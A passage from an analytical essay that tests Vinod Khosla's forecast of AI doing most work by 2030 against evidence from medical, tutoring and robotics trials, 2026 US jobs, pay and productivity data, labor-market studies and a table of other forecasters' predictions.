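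Robots with specialized training do better. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, in a proof of concept. If that means one failure in 25 parts, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would leave 20 for someone else to sort out. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do. He had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots did both by sight. They learned each task from a person who steered the robot through it hundreds of times. A farm worker's job contains many such tasks, in mud and changing light, so Khosla's date for manual work depends on robots learning each new task from far fewer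 demonstrations.

### AI doctors

The strongest medical evidence is for AI that helps a professional. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI software sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet that 1.55 women per thousand in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, against 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial rules out a much higher rate with AI. AI therefore removed almost half the work in one of a radiologist's tasks, though a radiologist still read every scan.

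Korom and colleagues (2025), some of them from OpenAI, compared clinicians in Kenya with and without an AI that flagged possible mistakes, across 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients did not report clearly better recoveries.

There is less evidence on AI working alone. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors describe 159 cases by text chat to either Google's AMIE system or a primary care doctor. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But text chat suits an AI better than a doctor, and actors have no illness to examine. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot, Therabot, on real patients, randomly assigning 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to four weeks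 with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among depressed users, a large advantage over the waiting list of more than 0.8 standard deviations. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff monitored the conversations so that they could step in.

Results are worse when the public uses AI without help. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever source they normally would. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using them did so in under 35%, and did no better than the comparison group, partly because they left out important details or missed the chatbot's correct suggestion. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions,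 but Khosla's free AI doctor would still have to work for members of the public using it without help.

Regulators have let AI act without a clinician in a few narrow cases. The US Food and Drug Administration has allowed software to diagnose diabetic eye disease since 2018, and European certification has let a program called ChestLink report normal chest X-rays by itself since 2022. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The pilot is a small exception to Khosla's 2025 statement that AI can't legally prescribe alone. Illinois, by contrast, banned AI from providing therapy by itself in 2025.

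Khosla also writes in his essay that an AI handles intake for 40% of mental health clinics in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). This is almost certainly Limbic Access, a chatbot that people use to refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, England's service for adults with anxiety and depression. Khosla Ventures led a $14 million investment in its maker, Limbic, in 2024. The 40% seems to be the company's own count of Talking Therapies services that use the chatbot, so it leaves out children's clinics, hospitals and teams that treat severe illness. The chatbot also does only part of the intake, gathering information before a clinician assesses the patient. Habicht and colleagues (2024), several of them Limbic employees, found that referrals rose 15% at services that used it and 6% at similar ones that didn't. The extra referrals are good for patients but give therapists more work.

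### AI tutors

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports perhaps the best result for AI teaching on its own. Each of 194 physics students learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor at home. They learned more than twice as much from the AI, in less time, with an effect of 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. Few educational experiments find an effect that large. But the study covered only two lessons, the students were all at Harvard, and instructors had written the worked solutions that the AI used.

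The closest test of Khosla's AI intern with younger pupils is a 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message that Google's LearnLM model drafted, and sent 76% of them with little or no change. Pupils taught this way solved 66% of the first problems on their next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had human tutors alone. With so few pupils, it is safer to conclude that the supervised AI did about as well as the tutors.

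Students can do worse on exams after practising with an ordinary chatbot. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students a standard chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. The standard chatbot raised scores in mathematics practice sessions by 48%, but its users later scored 17% lower than the students without AI on an exam that everyone took unaided. The version with hints removed most of this harm but did not raise exam scores. Both versions could do the mathematics, but that was not enough to make them good tutors.

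### Checking, trust and untested work

Because people have to check the work, AI needs a high success rate to do 80% of it. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking the AI's attempt takes her one hour, and she redoes every failure from scratch. (GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison.) If the AI succeeds half the time, she spends an average of four and a half hours per task. At 85%, she spends about two hours. For her time to fall to 1.4 hours, a fifth of the original seven, the AI has to succeed 94% of the time. If she could check its work in half an hour, a success rate of 87% would be enough.

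Handing the checking to another AI doesn't work well yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. People may also get worse at checking once they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22% afterwards. Other things may have changed at the clinics, but if AI caused the drop, Khosla's supervising doctors will slowly lose the skill they need to supervise.

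Responsibility is harder to measure. A test can show that an AI's audits are as accurate as an accountant's, but someone still has to sign them and pay if they are wrong. For an audit, it seems fair to call this a limit on adoption rather than on the AI's capability. That is less convincing for teaching or therapy, where trust is part of what makes the service work. A teenager, for example, may do her algebra mainly because a teacher she likes will notice if she doesn't.

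Nobody has built a test for some kinds of work. The freelance index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires a client or a team. They acknowledge that an AI could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at the work they left out. Much of an ordinary job, such as calming an angry customer or realizing that the client has asked for the wrong thing, produces no file to grade. Nobody knows whether such work fills 10% of the average week or 40%. If AI can't do it, it can fill only 20% of the work in the jobs covered by the 80/80 forecast.

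## Jobs and pay so far, and what other forecasters expect

Employers don't yet seem to have replaced many people with AI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, though economists had expected them to rise by about 90,000. But a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so payrolls may actually have risen.

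Unemployment is low partly because there are fewer workers. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. With net immigration close to zero, the country also needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker puts recent job growth at 47,000 a month, which he says would be enough by most estimates.

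There is little sign that AI is displacing workers in ways the unemployment rate misses. The rate doesn't count people who lose a job and stop looking, but the number who had given up because they thought there were no jobs was 448,000 in October, about the same as in August. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. Unemployment among graduates was 2.6%. But the information sector, which includes software publishing, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October.

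These figures also come from a boom. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). If they do so again, the next recession will be better evidence of how many workers AI displaces than 2026 has been.

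### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about one for every 800 people now employed in the US. It averages 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

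The count could be too low or too high. It leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It also includes any cut a company blamed on AI, and adopting AI sounds better to investors than falling sales. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar count, which fell from a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become much less useful in those months, so the count probably depends heavily on what companies want to say. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, without having an AI that can do the work.

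Goldman's own model, which doesn't rely on company announcements, put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of employment.

Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs. The figure is an estimate of growth above trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The jobs also come from spending on AI, so they would exist even if the AI turned out to be useless.

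### Pay and productivity

Hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier. Khosla expects labor to lose value, but he also expects prices to fall by 2035, and there is no sign of that yet.

Labor's share of national income fits his argument better. Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income from July to September, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the same quarter.

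However, the decline in labor's share began long before today's AI. A different official measure, which covers businesses and counts some income of the self-employed, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Most of that drop came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant companies and older kinds of automation. AI may be adding to the decline now, but possibly by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing, which would lower labor's share even if AI did nobody's job.

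Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, about the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary a lot. The bureau published both figures before the government raised its estimate of economic growth, so it will probably revise them up a little. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

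### Studies that try to isolate AI's effect

National totals can hide a large effect on a small group, and the best-known evidence of displacement concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab used payroll records for millions of Americans. They ranked occupations by exposure, which estimates how much of the work AI could do or speed up but does not measure job loss. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The three economists later raised the figure to 16%, and in August 2026 a study from the same lab put employment in the exposed group about 19% below its expected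 level, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same company in the same month, so a bad year for tech companies can't explain the gap by itself. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after many companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic. A company that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers long before it stops hiring junior maintenance staff, which would produce a gap even without AI.

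The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found much less change in October 2025. It used the government's household survey to compare how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with similar periods after office computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing only about one percentage point faster than in the early internet years, and the change had started before ChatGPT. The share of people in occupations highly exposed to AI had barely changed.

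Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who used AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. Users said they saved about 3% of their time, but the effect on pay and hours was close to zero. A later version of the paper rules out an average effect larger than 2% after two years. However, the data end in 2024, when the models were far weaker.

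*Labor market impacts of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, is perhaps the most useful study from 2026 because it ranks occupations by their exposure to AI based partly on what people actually use AI for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers compared with those who had no exposure. But people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, but it isn't obvious which findings would benefit the company.

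These findings conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up roughly 8% of American employment. If a third of them work in highly exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall is about 0.5% of all jobs, which the Yale method could easily miss. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it would miss most of the harm to people who never got hired. Most likely, AI has made it harder for some young people to start certain careers and has done little to everyone else so far. It is still unclear how much of the young workers' problem comes from AI and how much from interest rates.

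Goldman's more recent work suggests that the effect is spreading. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman's economists called it "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" in August 2026, but that an October memo found signs of it in finance, telecoms and administrative services. Industries that use more AI now have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, which may be partly due to AI, though those industries differ in other ways too. Goldman also found that displaced workers aged 35 and over suffer most, with job searches about five weeks longer, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is compatible with the Stanford results, because young people may lose more chances of a first job even though older people who lose a job have more trouble finding another.

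### How much employers use AI

One reason for the small effects is that most US workplaces don't use AI yet. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 25.0% do, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The share expected to use it within six months is almost certainly 28.2% in total, because six months earlier businesses had predicted a total of about 22.7%. Lichtenberg instead writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use it, which would bring the total above half.

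A workplace counts as a user if it uses AI in any business function, so a dental office where the receptionist drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a software company that writes most of its code with AI. Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, about 70% of almost 6,000 executives in four countries said their firms used AI. More than 80% of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

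Working hours are a better measure to compare with Khosla's forecast. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run a national survey of AI use, estimated that Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, and that it saved 1.6% of all working hours. Khosla's forecast implies that AI could do the work of 64% of all working hours (80% of 80%). The share of hours spent using AI will have risen since August 2025, but it is probably still far below 64%.

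The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people do with Anthropic's model Claude. By the January 2026 edition, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. In the first edition, a year earlier, they had used it for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4% of jobs. A task can count even when only a small fraction of the people in that job use Claude for it, so these figures don't show how much of the work Claude does. The index also covers only one company's customers.

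### What the forecast would do to productivity

If AI took over 64% of today's working hours and total output stayed the same, people would work only the other 36%, and output per human hour would rise to about 2.8 times its present level (1 ÷ 0.36). That is growth of about 4% a year over 25 years, Khosla's original deadline, or about 23% a year over five years.

American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year in the boom from 1947 to 1973, and by about 3% in the best years of the internet boom. So even the 25-year version of the forecast would need faster sustained growth than the country has had since the Second World War, and the five-year version has no precedent. At the current 2.1% a year, output per hour would take about 49 years, until around 2075, to rise as much as the forecast implies.

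This comparison measures how much people use AI rather than what it can do. An AI that could do an accountant's work doesn't raise productivity while the accountant still does it herself. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories got most of their productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, because they first had to redesign their buildings and methods around electric motors. If AI takes even a quarter as long, Khosla could be right about 2030 and that year's productivity figures could still look ordinary.

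The figures could also miss some of the benefit. A patient who gets good advice from a free AI doctor is better off, but a free consultation adds almost nothing to measured output.

### Other people's forecasts

The most natural forecast to compare with Khosla's comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In April and May 2026, it asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on past questions) said 2047.

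Several well-known people in technology expect large changes sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, said on The Tonight Show in February 2025 that within ten years people would not be needed "for most things", and that good medical advice and tutoring would be free. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, predicted in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AI would be technically able to replace 40% to 50% of American jobs within ten to twenty years.

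Forecasts from employers and banks are smaller than Khosla's. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 large employers, predicted in January 2025 that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear. Those totals cover all causes, including aging populations and the move to clean energy, and AI and data processing accounted for only 9 million of the losses and 11 million of the gains. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of displacement to just over 9% of American jobs, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). The headline uses "will", but the estimate is of jobs that AI "could" displace.

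| Forecaster | What it measures | Share | Date | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, 2025–2026 | Capability | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | About 2030 | Owns part of OpenAI and other AI companies |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Capability | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | Varies by panelist |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Capability | The same | 2047 | Varies by panelist |
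| Lee, 2018 | Capability | 40% to 50% of US jobs | 2028 to 2038 | Invests in AI companies |
| Gates, 2025 | Mostly capability | "Most things" | 2035 | Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder |
| Amodei, 2025 | Displacement | Half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Runs Anthropic |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Displacement, all causes | 92 million jobs lost, 170 million created | 2030 | Large companies fund it |
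| Goldman, 2026 | Displacement | Just over 9% of US jobs | Not stated | Does business with AI companies |

Khosla's date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's, but his claim is weaker in several ways. An AI that did 80% of an average accountant's work, with the accountant checking it, would count towards his forecast. It would have to do the whole job better than nine out of ten accountants to meet the panel's standard. Khosla's forecast can also come true without the hardest fifth of jobs, whereas a single occupation that AI can't do well enough would delay the panel's milestone. His claim is stronger in one respect, because it includes physical work, which the panel mostly leaves out. Someone could therefore consistently accept 2030 for most office work and 2050 for the panel's milestone.

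Small changes in a question can also shift the answers by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. A job is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. That is a good reason not to put too much weight on any one panel's median.

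Lee's forecast uses nearly the same measure as Khosla's but was much more cautious. He made it before modern language models existed and expected creative work to be relatively safe, yet graphic design is now one of the fields where Goldman sees job losses. Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check, and its deadline is May 2030. Unemployment of 10% would mean about 17 million people out of work, 10 million more than in November 2026.

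Lee, Gates and Amodei, like Khosla, stand to gain if investors believe that AI will soon do most work. They may still be right, and they may have invested or started companies because they already believed it. But none of them loses much if the date passes without this happening, while the superforecasters at least have records of accuracy to protect.
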